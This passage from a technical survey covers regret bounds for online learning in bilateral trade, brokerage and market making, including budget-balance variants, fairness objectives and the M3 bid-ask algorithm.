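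As in auctions, a restriction to whole cents removes the last two obstacles. It doesn't solve the problem of correlated valuations, because populations A and B already meet that restriction.

A broker who posts one price and sees only whether a trade took place, rather than each trader's answer, also has linear regret, even under the most favourable assumptions in the table. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this by constructing two populations, each with independent valuations and bounded densities. At each price, the probability of a trade is the same in both populations, so the broker cannot tell them apart, but their best prices differ.

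### Quoting two prices

A broker may quote p to the seller and a higher price q to the buyer, and keep the difference if they trade. This satisfies weak budget balance, which forbids a loss in any round but permits a profit. Strong budget balance forbids both, so p must equal q. Any single price between p and q would create at least as much gain from trade, so the only reason to quote two prices is to learn.

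By quoting separate prices to the buyer and the seller, the broker can estimate each term in the decomposition. To estimate the buyer's share at p = 0.4, it offers the seller 0.4, draws the buyer's price uniformly between 0.4 and 1, and records 0.6 if they trade and 0 otherwise. If the seller's valuation is s = 0.2 and the buyer's is b = 0.7, they trade half the time, so the average record is 0.3, which equals b − p. To estimate the seller's share, the broker quotes the buyer 0.4, draws the seller's price uniformly between 0 and 0.4, and records 0.4 if they trade. The average is 0.2, which equals p − s. The method only requires observing whether the trade happened, which is one bit, and it works whatever the correlation between the valuations.

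However, each test gives information about only one price and may lose a valuable trade. With a million rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm tests about 32 prices roughly a thousand times each, up to logarithmic factors, and then posts the best one in the remaining rounds. Its regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 here, for any joint distribution of the buyer's and seller's values with a bounded density.

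The same rate holds if the distribution changes from round to round. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) lets an adversary choose a new σ-smooth distribution in each round after seeing the earlier rounds. With full feedback, one price is enough for regret of order √T, up to logarithms. With one or two bits of feedback, two prices give regret of order T^(3/4), which the paper proves is optimal.

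In the lower-bound construction, a broker choosing among K candidate prices learns nothing useful by posting them. To test a candidate, it must post a separate pair of prices, which adds a constant amount of regret per round. Finding an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² tests per candidate, and the construction can include about 1/ε candidates, so the full search adds about 1/ε³ regret. Ignoring the advantage adds about εT. The two are equal at ε = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). If the broker saw its own payoff after each round, it could search while posting the candidates, and regret would fall to T^(2/3).

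### Settling for half the optimum

Quoting separate prices to the buyer and the seller does not guarantee sublinear regret when an adversary chooses valuations that are not smooth. *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade* (Azar, Fiat and Fusco, 2022) therefore compares the broker with only a fraction of the benchmark. It defines α-regret as the gain of the best fixed price minus α times the broker's gain. If 2-regret is sublinear, the broker's average gain per round is at least half that of the best fixed price, minus a term that goes to zero.

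The factor 2 comes from the grid. Suppose the best price lies between two neighbouring grid prices that are 1/K apart. Any trade at the best price with a gain of more than 1/K could also have happened at one of those neighbours. The total gains at the two neighbours therefore add up to at least the total gain at the best price minus T/K, so one neighbour must yield at least about half the best price's gain. No smaller factor is possible, even with full feedback, because under the shrinking-interval adversary the gain is about 1/2 per round at the fixed price, while the broker can achieve only about 1/4.

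With full feedback, 2-regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. With only one or two bits of feedback per round, Azar and colleagues achieve 2-regret of order T^(3/4) by quoting two random prices, and the lower bound is of order T^(2/3). A broker who can quote only one price cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the benchmark with such limited feedback.

### Balancing the budget over the whole horizon

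*No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) achieves no regret against the full benchmark by relaxing the budget constraint. Global budget balance requires only that the broker not lose money in total over the T rounds, so the broker can spend profits from some rounds on subsidies in others, as a ride-hailing platform might.

With a small subsidy, the broker can use a grid of prices without losing any trade that the best price would produce. Suppose the best price is 0.537 and the grid has steps of 0.01. The broker offers the seller 0.54 and charges the buyer 0.53, so everyone who would accept 0.537 accepts these prices too. The broker pays 0.01 per trade, and any additional trades lose at most 0.01 of value each. With K grid steps, the total deficit and the loss from using the grid are therefore each at most T/K over T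 rounds. Both bounds hold without any assumption about the valuations.

The broker must first earn the money for these subsidies, and large margins prevent trades. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that earning this money adds little regret. Suppose some price p would have created a large total gain, with at least half going to the buyers. We can group those buyers by their surplus b − p into ranges from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. Only about log T ranges matter, so one of them holds at least about a 1/log T share of the surplus. The broker can turn at least half of this share into profit by offering the seller p and charging the buyer p plus the bottom of that range. The same argument applies if most of the gain would have gone to the sellers.

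A large possible gain thus implies a sizeable possible profit. The algorithm first learns to maximize profit, which the broker can always observe, and stops when the broker has collected a set amount β. Until then, no fixed price could have created a gain much larger than β·log T plus the loss from learning, so a broker who never reaches β has missed little gain. Once the broker has the money, the algorithm switches to the subsidized price pairs and learns which creates the most gain.

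With full feedback, β and K are both √T, and regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of valuations. However, the proved bound is 92·(log T)^(3/2)·√T, which is large enough to exceed T when T is a million.

With one-bit feedback, β is T^(3/4) and K is T^(1/4). The second phase divides a million rounds into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block it reserves about 32 randomly placed rounds, one for each pair of grid prices, and uses each reserved round to estimate its pair's gain with random prices like those described above. Hedge uses the estimates to choose prices for the next block. Random placement protects the estimates against an adversary who knows the method. The reserved rounds, the subsidies and the slower learning each add about T^(3/4) to the regret.

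### The rates after 2025

Bernasconi and colleagues could prove only that regret under partial feedback must be at least of order T^(5/7). Chen and colleagues closed the gap. Without any bound on the density, and up to logarithmic factors, the minimax rates are now:

| Valuations | Per-round balance, full feedback | Per-round balance, one or two bits | Global balance, full feedback | Global balance, one or two bits |
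|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer independent | √T | T | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Correlated | √T | T | √T | T^(3/4) |
| Adversarial | T | T | √T | T^(3/4) |

For independent valuations, a broker that sees two bits can reach T^(2/3) regret by adding an initial profit-earning phase to Scouting Bandits. Doing so with one bit required a new method, which Chen and colleagues call fractal elimination. If the broker offers the seller p and asks the buyer for q, the trade happens with probability P(S ≤ p)·P(B ≥ q). Taking the ratio of the trade probabilities for two seller prices at the same buyer price cancels the buyer's probability and shows how much less often sellers accept the lower price. The broker can then rescale what it learned about buyers at one seller price and use it at another. This reduces the number of expensive tests, and as the broker discards poor candidates, it tests prices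 closer to those worth posting anyway.

The proof of the T^(3/4) lower bound must account for a broker who spends profit on subsidies to create more gain than any fixed price would. Chen and colleagues construct populations in which these subsidies do create extra gain, but less than the broker gave up to earn the money.

*Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback* (2026) also studies a broker who sees one side's valuation and only a yes or no from the other. For independent valuations under global balance, Chen and colleagues prove that T^(2/3) is still the best possible rate. Seeing one side's valuation therefore does not improve the rate, and the broker needs both to reach √T.

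*Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2025) allows the broker to end with a deficit. When the allowed deficit is of order T^β, with β between 3/4 and 6/7, the best possible regret is of order T^(1−β/3), up to logarithmic factors. Allowing a deficit of up to T^(3/4) gives no better rate than allowing none, and raising the limit above T^(6/7) does not improve the rate further.

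The algorithm starts with a coarse set of subsidized price pairs. A wide gap between the two prices does little harm if it rarely leads to trades that destroy value, so the algorithm splits a pair into two narrower ones only when such trades are frequent. This leaves fewer pairs to compare, which speeds up learning.

This tradeoff looks poor for the broker. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, raising the permitted deficit from about 32,000 to 139,000 lowers regret from about 32,000 to 19,000. The traders receive the subsidy, so it costs the broker money but does not reduce the total for the broker and traders combined.

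### Stronger benchmarks and other goals

A broker that may use profits from some rounds to cover losses in others can sometimes do better than any single fixed price. Suppose that in half the pairs the seller values the item at 0 and the buyer at 0.48, and in the other half the seller values it at 0.52 and the buyer at 1. Any fixed price leads to trade in at most one of these groups, so the average gain from trade is at most 0.24 per round. Paying sellers 0.52 and charging buyers 0.48 leads both groups to trade and raises the gain to 0.48, but the broker loses 0.04 per trade. It can cover this loss by paying sellers 0 and charging buyers 0.48 in one round out of seven, which earns 0.24 on average in that round. The broker then breaks even on average, and the gain from trade is about 0.45 per round.

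Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the best distribution over price pairs that balances the budget on average can create up to twice as much gain as the best fixed price. An algorithm with sublinear regret against the best fixed price therefore has sublinear 2-regret against the best distribution. Against an adversary, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best distribution, as is also true for a bidder with a budget. They also rule out sublinear α-regret for α slightly above 1, which left open the larger values below 2. *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies regret against the best distribution.

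A broker who knows something about each item can also be measured against a stronger benchmark. In *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026), each round comes with a list of public features, such as the age and mileage of a used car. The seller's valuation s and the buyer's valuation b are each a weighted combination of these features, with separate fixed weights that the broker does not know. Because the features determine both valuations, the benchmark can be a broker who knows s and b in every round and sets the price accordingly.

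Other work studies a broker who maximizes profit rather than the traders' gain. The broker pays the seller p, charges the buyer q, and earns q − p per trade. With independent uniform valuations, it should offer the seller 1/3 and charge the buyer 2/3, for an average profit of 1/27 per round. The average gain from trade is then 2/27 per round, about 40% less than under the best single price.

The broker sees this profit after every round, unlike the gain from trade, but must search over two prices. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies this search when the broker sees only whether the trade succeeded. Earlier methods for learning posted prices from this feedback had regret of order T^(3/4) and, for independent rounds, T^(7/10). For a class of well-behaved distributions, the paper uses the concavity of the logarithm of expected profit in the two prices, which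 lets the broker search for a single peak instead of testing a whole grid.

*Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) compares the broker with a much richer class of mechanisms than fixed prices. These mechanisms use the traders' valuations to compute what each side pays or receives, so the broker has to collect those valuations rather than just yes-or-no answers.

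## Brokerage between traders who may buy or sell

In many markets, people decide whether to buy or sell only once they hear a price. This is common in over-the-counter markets, where people trade through brokers instead of on a central exchange. Bolić, Cesari and Colomboni (2023), in *An Online Learning Theory of Brokerage*, list stocks, derivatives, art, precious metals, oil, gas and cryptocurrencies among the assets traded this way. Over-the-counter trading in the United States exceeded 50 trillion dollars in 2020.

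In this model, two new traders arrive in every round, and their valuations are independent draws from one unknown distribution on [0, 1]. The broker posts a price p. A trader who values the asset at less than p wants to sell, and one who values it at more than p wants to buy. If the valuations are 0.3 and 0.7, any price between them leads to a trade with a gain of 0.4. At a price of 0.8, both traders want to sell, so no trade occurs. Unlike a market maker, the broker never holds the asset. The benchmark is the best fixed price.

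Brokerage becomes bilateral trade with correlated valuations if we call the trader with the lower valuation the seller and the other the buyer. In bilateral trade with correlated valuations, a broker who posts one price generally has linear regret under two-bit feedback. In brokerage, however, a single distribution determines which pairs meet, and regret can be of order √T.

### Why the mean is the best price

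Bolić and colleagues prove that if the density of the valuations is at most M, the best price is the mean valuation μ, and a price at distance δ from μ loses at most Mδ² per round on average.

If valuations are uniform, M is 1. The two traders are on opposite sides of p with probability 2p(1−p), and their valuations then differ by 1/2 on average, so the expected gain is p(1−p). This gain is 0.25 at a price of 0.5 and 0.24 at a price of 0.4, so the loss is 0.01, which is δ² for δ = 0.1.

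To see why the mean μ is the best price, suppose the broker raises the price slightly above p. This affects trade only if one trader's valuation lies between the old price and the new one. That trader wanted to buy before and now wants to sell. If the other trader's valuation w is above p, the increase creates a trade with a gain of w − p. If w is below p, it prevents a trade with a gain of p − w. Either way, the gain changes by w − p, which averages to μ − p. Raising the price therefore increases the expected gain when p is below μ and reduces it when p is above μ.

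The expected gain from trade has slope 2f(p)(μ − p) at price p, where f is the density of the valuations and μ is their mean. The factor of 2 appears because the price may pass either trader's valuation. If the density is at most M, the slope at distance x from the mean is at most 2Mx in size. Integrating from 0 to δ shows that setting the price δ away from the mean reduces the expected gain by at most Mδ². Zhao (2026), in *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations*, uses this slope to extend the result to valuations without an upper limit.

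### Learning the mean

With full feedback, the broker can post the average of all the valuations it has seen, an algorithm called Follow the Mean. After t rounds, the expected squared error of this average is at most 1/(8t), so the expected loss in the next round is at most M/(8t). Over T rounds, these losses add up to order M log T. For uniform valuations and a million rounds, Bolić and colleagues bound the regret at about 4. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order than M log T.

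When the buyer and seller roles are fixed, regret is of order √T even with full feedback, because two distant prices may earn almost the same. When traders may either buy or sell, a small error in the estimated mean changes the price only slightly.

With two-bit feedback, the broker sees only whether each trader wants to buy or sell at the posted price. It can still estimate the mean valuation by drawing prices uniformly between 0 and 1. A trader with a valuation of 0.7 wants to buy at 70% of these prices, so the probability that a trader wants to buy equals the mean valuation. The broker can therefore post random prices for N rounds, calculate the share of traders who wanted to buy, and post that share as the price in the remaining rounds. Bolić and colleagues use evenly spaced prices instead of random ones, which works equally well.

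The broker loses at most N over the N test rounds. The estimate's squared error is at most about 1/N, so the broker loses at most about MT/N over the remaining rounds. These two bounds are equal at N = √(MT), which gives regret of order √(MT). With uniform valuations and a million rounds, the broker uses 1,000 test rounds and its regret is at most about 2,000.

Testing first and then committing usually gives regret of order T^(2/3), as it did in first-price auctions, because the loss per round is proportional to the error. When the loss is proportional to the square of the error, 1,000 test rounds out of a million are enough, rather than 10,000, because an error of 0.03 loses only about 0.001 per round.

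No algorithm can improve on √(MT). In the proof, the mean depends on how valuations are spread between 1/7 and 2/7, and the broker can learn this only by posting prices in that range, which loses at least 1/50 each time. If the spread shifts by ε, the broker needs about 1/ε² such rounds to learn the direction. Ignoring the shift loses about Mε²T. Both losses are of order √(MT) when ε = (MT)^(−1/4). Quoting different prices to the two traders would not improve this rate.

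### Valuations that many traders share

The mean may not be the best price if many traders have exactly the same valuation. At a price equal to that valuation, they are willing to trade with anyone whose valuation is higher or lower. Suppose valuations are 0, 0.49 or 1 with equal probability. The average gain is 0.34 at the mean, which is about 0.497, but 0.44 at a price of exactly 0.49.

Yes-or-no answers cannot locate such a price exactly, so without a bound on the density, worst-case regret under two-bit feedback is at least T/9. With full feedback, the broker sees which valuations are common, and worst-case regret is of order √T. No algorithm can improve on this order, because two common valuations may be almost equally good prices.

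A broker with full feedback doesn't need to know which case applies. It can set the price at the mean of past valuations and, if some valuation appears twice, switch to the price with the highest estimated gain. A repeat has probability zero if the distribution has a density. Bolić and colleagues prove that this method gives regret of order M log T if the density is bounded by M, and of order √T otherwise.

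### Maximizing the number of trades

Brokers usually earn money only when a trade happens, so they may care more about the number of trades than about the traders' gains. *Trading Volume Maximization with Online Learning* (Cesari and Colomboni, 2024) studies this objective in the same model. If F(p) is the probability of a valuation below p and F is continuous, a trade happens with probability 2F(p)(1−F(p)). This is highest at the median, where half of all meetings lead to a trade. Any other price p yields 2(1/2 − F(p))² fewer trades per round on average.

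The mean and the median can be far apart. Suppose three quarters of traders have valuations uniform between 0 and 0.2, and the rest have valuations uniform between 0.8 and 1. The mean is 0.3 and the median is about 0.13. Posting the median instead of the mean raises the share of meetings that lead to a trade from 37.5% to 50%, but lowers the average gain per meeting from 0.30 to 0.23. The new trades are mostly between people who value the asset almost equally, while some trades with large gains no longer happen.

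With full feedback, posting the median of past valuations gives regret of order log T. The bound requires only that F is continuous, because the loss depends on how many traders' valuations lie between the price and the median, not on how far apart the two are.

With two-bit feedback, the broker can find the median by binary search. It posts 1/2 until it is confident whether more or fewer than half of traders have valuations below 1/2, then moves to 1/4 or 3/4 accordingly. If F(p) differs from 1/2 by g, rejecting p takes about (log T)/g² rounds, each adding 2g² to the regret. Each step therefore adds about log T, regardless of g. If the density is at most M, about log(MT) steps are enough, so total regret is of order log(MT)·log T.

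The broker loses less while learning the median than while learning the mean because the useful prices to test are near the median. The mean also depends on valuations far from it, and the broker has to post poor prices to learn about those. However, the advantage only appears over long horizons. For M = 1 and a million rounds, the proven regret bounds are about 1,700 for the number of trades and 2,000 for the gain from trade. For a trillion rounds, they are about 6,600 and 2 million.

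| Objective | Distribution of valuations | Full feedback | Two-bit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from trade | density at most M | M log T | √(MT) |
| Gain from trade | any | √T | T |
| Number of trades | density at most M | log T | log(MT)·log T |
| Number of trades | continuous F | log T | T |
| Number of trades | any | √T | T |

The lower bound for the number of trades under two-bit feedback with bounded density is of order log(MT), so a factor of log T remains open. All the other rates in the table are optimal up to constants.

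### When the broker knows something about the asset

A broker usually knows which asset is being traded. In *A Parametric Contextual Online Learning Theory of Brokerage*, Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) assume that each asset has d public features and that its market value is a weighted sum of them, with fixed weights unknown to the broker. Each trader's valuation equals the market value plus independent noise with mean zero. The noise distribution may differ between traders and change from round to round.

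The mean is still the best price as long as the two traders' valuations have the same mean, even if their distributions differ, because the slope argument depends only on the other trader's average valuation. The benchmark can then be each round's best price, the market value, instead of one fixed price.

With two-bit feedback, the broker again learns from random prices. It records 1 if a trader wants to buy and 0 otherwise. These records average to the market value, so a linear regression on the features estimates the weights. Before each round, the broker calculates the uncertainty of its prediction for the current asset and posts a random price only if that uncertainty is above a threshold. For example, a broker who has already learned about gold may still need to experiment when the first oil contracts arrive.

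Regret is of order √(dMT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof of the lower bound divides the horizon into d blocks of T/d rounds, each with a feature that gives the broker no information about the other blocks. Regret in each block is about √(MT/d). With full feedback, regret is of order dM log T. Without a bound on the density, regret is linear in T even if the broker has full feedback and knows every market value in advance, because the best price also depends on the shape of the noise, which can change every round.

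Zhao studies the full-feedback version for markets with extreme valuations, where the variance may be infinite. If the average of |noise|^q is finite for some q between 1 and 2, regret is of order T^((2−q)/q), up to logarithms. For q = 1.5 this is T^(1/3). Because an ordinary average is unreliable in such markets, the algorithm divides its data into groups and takes the median of the group averages, so one extreme valuation can distort only one group's average. The algorithm doesn't need to know q.

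*A Tight Regret Analysis of Non-Parametric Repeated Contextual Brokerage* (Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni, 2025) assumes no formula for market values, only that similar assets have similar values. The broker can divide the d-dimensional feature space into (1/s)^d cells of width s and learn one price for each. Market values within a cell differ by at most about s, which adds about s²T to the regret over T rounds because each round's regret grows with the square of the pricing error.

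With full feedback, learning a price adds little more than a constant amount of regret per cell, or about (1/s)^d in total. Balancing this against s²T gives regret of order T^(d/(d+2)). With two-bit feedback, each cell adds regret of about the square root of the number of rounds spent there, and the total is of order T^((d+2)/(d+4)). Both rates are optimal. For two features and a million rounds, regret is about 1,000 with full feedback and 10,000 with two-bit feedback, ignoring constants. The algorithms start with a single cell and split cells only where many assets fall, so they don't need to know the horizon.

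Bachoc and colleagues also show that posting the market value always earns, on average, at least half as much as a broker who knows both valuations in advance and never misses a trade. It can earn little more than half if one trader's valuation is near 0 or 1 and the other's is just above or below 1/2. Every pair could then gain about 1/2, but a price of exactly 1/2 leads to a trade in only half the meetings.

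### Traders with different average valuations

Follow the Mean can fail if the two traders come from groups with different average valuations. Suppose one trader's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other's is uniform between 0.5 and 1. Their means are 0.5 and 0.75, and the average of all valuations is 0.625. For prices above 0.5, the slope of the expected gain is

1·(0.75 − p) + 2·(0.5 − p),

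where each trader's density multiplies the distance from p to the other trader's mean. The slope is zero at p ≈ 0.583. Posting 0.625 instead loses only 0.0026 per round, but the loss never shrinks, so it adds up to about 2,600 over a million rounds.

Cesari and Colomboni point out that the median result for the number of trades does not carry over to separate groups of buyers and sellers either. Assuming that the two traders' valuations are independent also excludes news that moves both in the same direction, unless the broker can observe it as a feature. If an adversary chooses the valuations, regret for the gain from trade is linear even with full feedback, as it is in fixed-role trade.

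### Dividing the gain fairly

The gain from trade doesn't depend on how the two sides divide it. *Fair Online Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) returns to fixed buyer and seller roles and sets the broker's reward equal to the smaller of the two traders' gains. If the seller's valuation is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.7, a price of 0.3 gives the seller 0.1 and the buyer 0.4, so the broker's reward is 0.1. The midpoint price, 0.45, gives each side 0.25, so the reward is 0.25.

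A broker who maximizes total gain can do badly on this measure. Suppose the buyer's valuation is always 1 and the seller's is 0 or 0.9 with equal probability. At a price of 0.9, both kinds of seller trade, and the total gain averages 0.55, but the smaller gain averages 0.05. At a price of 0.5, only sellers with valuation 0 trade, so the average total gain falls to 0.5, but the average smaller gain rises to 0.25. Any algorithm with no regret for total gain therefore has linear regret for fairness in this example.

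As with total gain, two-bit feedback does not reveal the broker's reward. But the smaller gain at price p equals the length of the range of distances u for which the seller would accept p − u and the buyer would accept p + u. If sellers' and buyers' valuations are independent, the broker can estimate the expected smaller gain by combining a seller's answer from one round with a buyer's answer from another. With a million rounds, the algorithm first posts 10,000 evenly spaced prices once each. For each candidate price, it counts the distances at which a seller accepted the price that far below it and a buyer accepted the price that far above it. It then posts, in all remaining rounds, the candidate with the highest count.

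Its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this exponent. This is the same rate as for total gain, but it does not require a bounded density, because moving the price by w changes the smaller gain by at most w. If the valuations are correlated, regret is linear under two-bit feedback. With full feedback, it is of order √T for any joint distribution.

Measuring fairness by the smaller of the two gains is strict, since any extra gain to the better-off side counts for nothing. In *Repeated Bilateral Trade*, Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026) consider a family of measures that ranges from the smaller gain to the geometric mean of the two. For gains of 0.1 and 0.4, the smaller gain is 0.1 and the geometric mean is 0.2. For every measure in the family, the best possible regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, if buyers and sellers are independent,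 and linear if they may be correlated. The test prices are the same for all the measures, so a platform can collect its data before deciding how much weight to give to equality.

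## Quoting bid and ask prices as a market maker

A market maker trades on its own account, whereas a broker brings a buyer and a seller together. The market maker posts a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell, so traders do not have to wait for someone who wants the opposite trade. The gap between the two prices is the spread. If the market maker buys 100 shares at 9.99 and sells them at 10.01, it makes a profit of 2.

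The price may move before the market maker resells what it bought. The market maker also risks trading with people who know more than it does, a problem called adverse selection, which Glosten and Milgrom modelled in 1985. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, use a version in which an asset will pay 4 or 0 with equal probability. A client's valuation is this payoff plus a personal amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The asset is worth 2 on average, but a market maker that asks 2 loses money. At that price, clients buy 66% of the time when the payoff is 4 and 34% of the time when it is 0, so the assets it sells pay 2.62 on average. It breaks even at an ask of 2.68, the Glosten–Milgrom price, and in theory competition pushes the ask down to this level. If clients' valuations were unrelated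 to the payoff, the break-even ask would be 2.

### Choosing among fixed spreads

A wide spread earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. Abernethy and Kale (2013), in *Adaptive Market Making via Online Learning*, study how to learn the best width when the price can follow almost any path. Each of their strategies keeps a window of fixed width b around the price. The strategy offers to buy one share at every price below the window and to sell one at every price above it. When the price leaves the window, the window moves just far enough to include it.

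Suppose the window runs from 100 to 104 and the price falls to 97. The strategy buys one share each at 99, 98 and 97, and the window moves to 97 to 101. If the price then rises to 104, the strategy sells one share each at 102, 103 and 104, for a total profit of 15. If the price falls by 50 and never recovers, the strategy holds about 50 shares, bought at an average of 25 above the current price, for a loss of about 1,250. This loss grows with the square of the price change and is roughly the same for every window width.

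The market maker can compute from the price path what every width would have earned, so it could use Hedge to choose among N widths. But Hedge does not account for switching costs, which arise here because each width has its own inventory. If the strategy with width 4 holds 50 shares and the one with width 10 holds 44, switching from the first to the second means selling 6 shares. Abernethy and Kale prove that a narrower window always lies inside a wider one, and that a strategy's inventory equals the distance its window has fallen. Two inventories therefore never differ by more than the difference in widths. If the price moves by at most a fixed amount per round, adjusting the inventory costs little, because Hedge changes its weights slowly.

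Regret against the best width is then of order √(T log N). The analysis assumes that there are no trading fees and that the market maker's trades do not move the price. Low regret does not guarantee a profit, because every width loses money in a long decline.

### Buying and selling as two problems

*Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) removes the inventory by letting the market maker undo each trade immediately at the market price. This is realistic when an asset trades on two exchanges and one has a narrower spread. The market maker can then quote prices on the exchange with the wider spread and undo its trades on the other.

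In each round, a trader arrives with a private valuation V, and the market maker posts a bid B and an ask A, with B ≤ A. The trader sells if V ≤ B, buys if V > A, and otherwise does nothing. The market price M then becomes known, and the market maker earns

(M − B)·1{V ≤ B} + (A − M)·1{V > A},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a bid of 0.4, an ask of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5, it earns 0.1 from a trade in either direction. If the market price turns out to be 0.35, buying at 0.4 loses 0.05.

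The market maker sees M and whether the trader bought, sold or did nothing, but never sees V. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of bid and ask prices. Fixed prices would be a poor benchmark for an asset whose price drifts, so all prices can instead be measured relative to a reference price that is public before each round. A fixed pair then means, for example, bidding 2 cents below the reference and asking 3 cents above it.

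The buying term of the market maker's payoff equals the payoff of a bidder in a first-price auction who bids B for an item of unknown value M when the highest rival bid is V. The selling term equals the profit of a seller who posts a price A to a customer with valuation V and learns the item's cost M only afterwards.

The unknown cost makes posted pricing harder. When the cost is zero, lowering the price by a cent never reduces profit by more than a cent. When the cost is unknown, a lower price may lead the seller to sell at a loss. For example, lowering the price from 0.50 to 0.49 may win a customer with valuation 0.495 when the item costs 0.90. Without a further assumption, a grid of prices can therefore fail to include one that earns nearly as much as the best price.

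One such assumption is that valuations have a bounded density. Another is that rounds are independent draws and the market price is independent of the trader's valuation V. Under this second assumption, an ask of a earns (a − μ)·P(V > a) on average, where μ is the mean market price. The best ask is never below μ, and above μ each additional sale is profitable on average. Rounding the ask down to a grid price that is still above μ therefore reduces expected profit by at most the gap between grid prices.

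### The M3 algorithm

Since the payoff is a sum, the market maker could run one algorithm for the auction problem, which recommends a bid X, and another for the pricing problem, which recommends an ask P. But X may be higher than P, and a market maker cannot offer to buy at 0.7 and sell at 0.3. When this happens, M3 (short for "meta market making"), the algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, uses P as the bid and X as the ask.

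The swap always helps. When X is above P, there are three possible cases:

| Trader's valuation | Sum of the two separate payoffs | Payoff after the swap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| V ≤ P | M − X | M − P | X − P |
| P < V ≤ X | (M − X) + (P − M) = P − X | 0 | X − P |
| V > X | P − M | X − M | X − P |

Suppose X = 0.7, P = 0.3 and M = V = 0.5. On its own, the auction algorithm would buy at 0.7 and lose 0.2, and the pricing algorithm would sell at 0.3 and lose 0.2. After the swap, the bid is 0.3 and the ask is 0.7, so the trader does not trade and the payoff is 0. The swap improves the total payoff by 0.4, which equals X − P.

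Each algorithm must also receive the feedback it would get if it ran alone. The auction algorithm's feedback is whether V ≤ X, and the pricing algorithm's is whether V > P. After a swap, X is the ask and P is the bid, so V ≤ X exactly when the trader did not buy, and V > P exactly when the trader did not sell. Both algorithms therefore run as if the swap had not happened, and their regret guarantees still hold.

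It follows that the regrets add. M3 earns at least as much as the two algorithms would earn separately. The best fixed pair earns at most as much as the best fixed bid in the auction problem plus the best fixed price in the pricing problem, because those two can be chosen without the constraint B ≤ A. Subtracting gives

regret of M3 ≤ regret in the auction problem + regret in the pricing problem.

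A general method for learning two prices at once has regret of order T^(3/4). M3 learns each price separately, so its regret is of order T^(2/3) under either of the two assumptions above. If valuations have a bounded density, this rate holds even for adversarial rounds. With a million rounds, the market maker compares about 100 bids and about 100 asks instead of searching over pairs. However, the constant in the proven bound is about 100, so the bound is useful only when the horizon is well over a million rounds.

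### Buying information with a narrow spread

No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than T^(2/3), even if rounds are independent draws, market prices are independent of valuations, and both have bounded densities. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this with examples in which selling is never worthwhile, so the best ask is 1. Many bids earn the same on average, but those near one of about 1/ε possible bids earn up to ε more.

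A market maker that always asks 1 has to search for a bump in the usual way, losing about ε in each test round. But a market maker, unlike a bidder in an auction, can also post a bid and an ask close together around a suspected location and see directly how often a valuation falls between them.

Such narrow quotes are far more informative. For example, with ε = 0.01, telling a probability of 50% from 51% takes about 10,000 rounds, while telling 1% from 2% takes about 100. However, narrow quotes also lead to bad sales, which lose a constant amount per round. Constants aside, 100 such rounds lose as much as 10,000 rounds that lose 0.01 each, so the faster test does not reduce the total loss.

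The market maker can also choose any option in between, since raising the ask from just above the bid towards 1 gradually reduces both the information it gets and the money it loses. In the standard bandit problem, by contrast, the only way to learn about an action is to play it. The proof has to rule out every possible mixture of these tests, so it groups the price pairs by what they cost and reveal. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues believe this is the first lower bound for a problem with such a continuous tradeoff.

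### What uninformed traders are worth

If valuations have no bounded density and may depend on the market price, regret can be linear even when rounds are independent draws. The proof uses two numbers c < d that are near 1/2 and very close together. In half the rounds, the market price is 1 and the trader's valuation is c. In the other half, the market price is 0 and the valuation is d. A market maker that posts both prices between c and d buys for about 1/2 when the asset is worth 1 and sells for about 1/2 when it is worth 0, so it earns about 1/2 in every round. If both prices are above this gap or both are below it, the market maker trades in the same direction every time and earns about 0. As in the first-price auction, the gap is too narrow to find within the horizon, so regret is close to T/2.

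When traders' valuations are independent of market prices, traders know nothing about where the price is going. Regret then falls from T to T^(2/3), which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues see as evidence for the common view among practitioners that uninformed traders are good for market makers.

This evidence concerns how fast a market maker can learn, not the losses in the Glosten–Milgrom model, where informed traders buy when the asset is worth more. In the example with the gap, traders are willing to pay slightly more when the asset is worthless, so they would be ideal customers for a market maker who knew c and d. The market maker fails because it cannot find the right price. Requiring prices to be in whole cents would remove this difficulty but not the losses to informed traders.

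### What the order book reveals

Many exchanges publish a limit order book, a list of the orders that have not yet traded. Maran and Restelli (2026), in *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book*, argue that a market maker can therefore often see what a trader wanted when no trade takes place. In their model, if the trader's valuation V lies between the bid and the ask, there is no trade and the market maker earns nothing, but it sees V. Otherwise it sees only whether the trader bought or sold.

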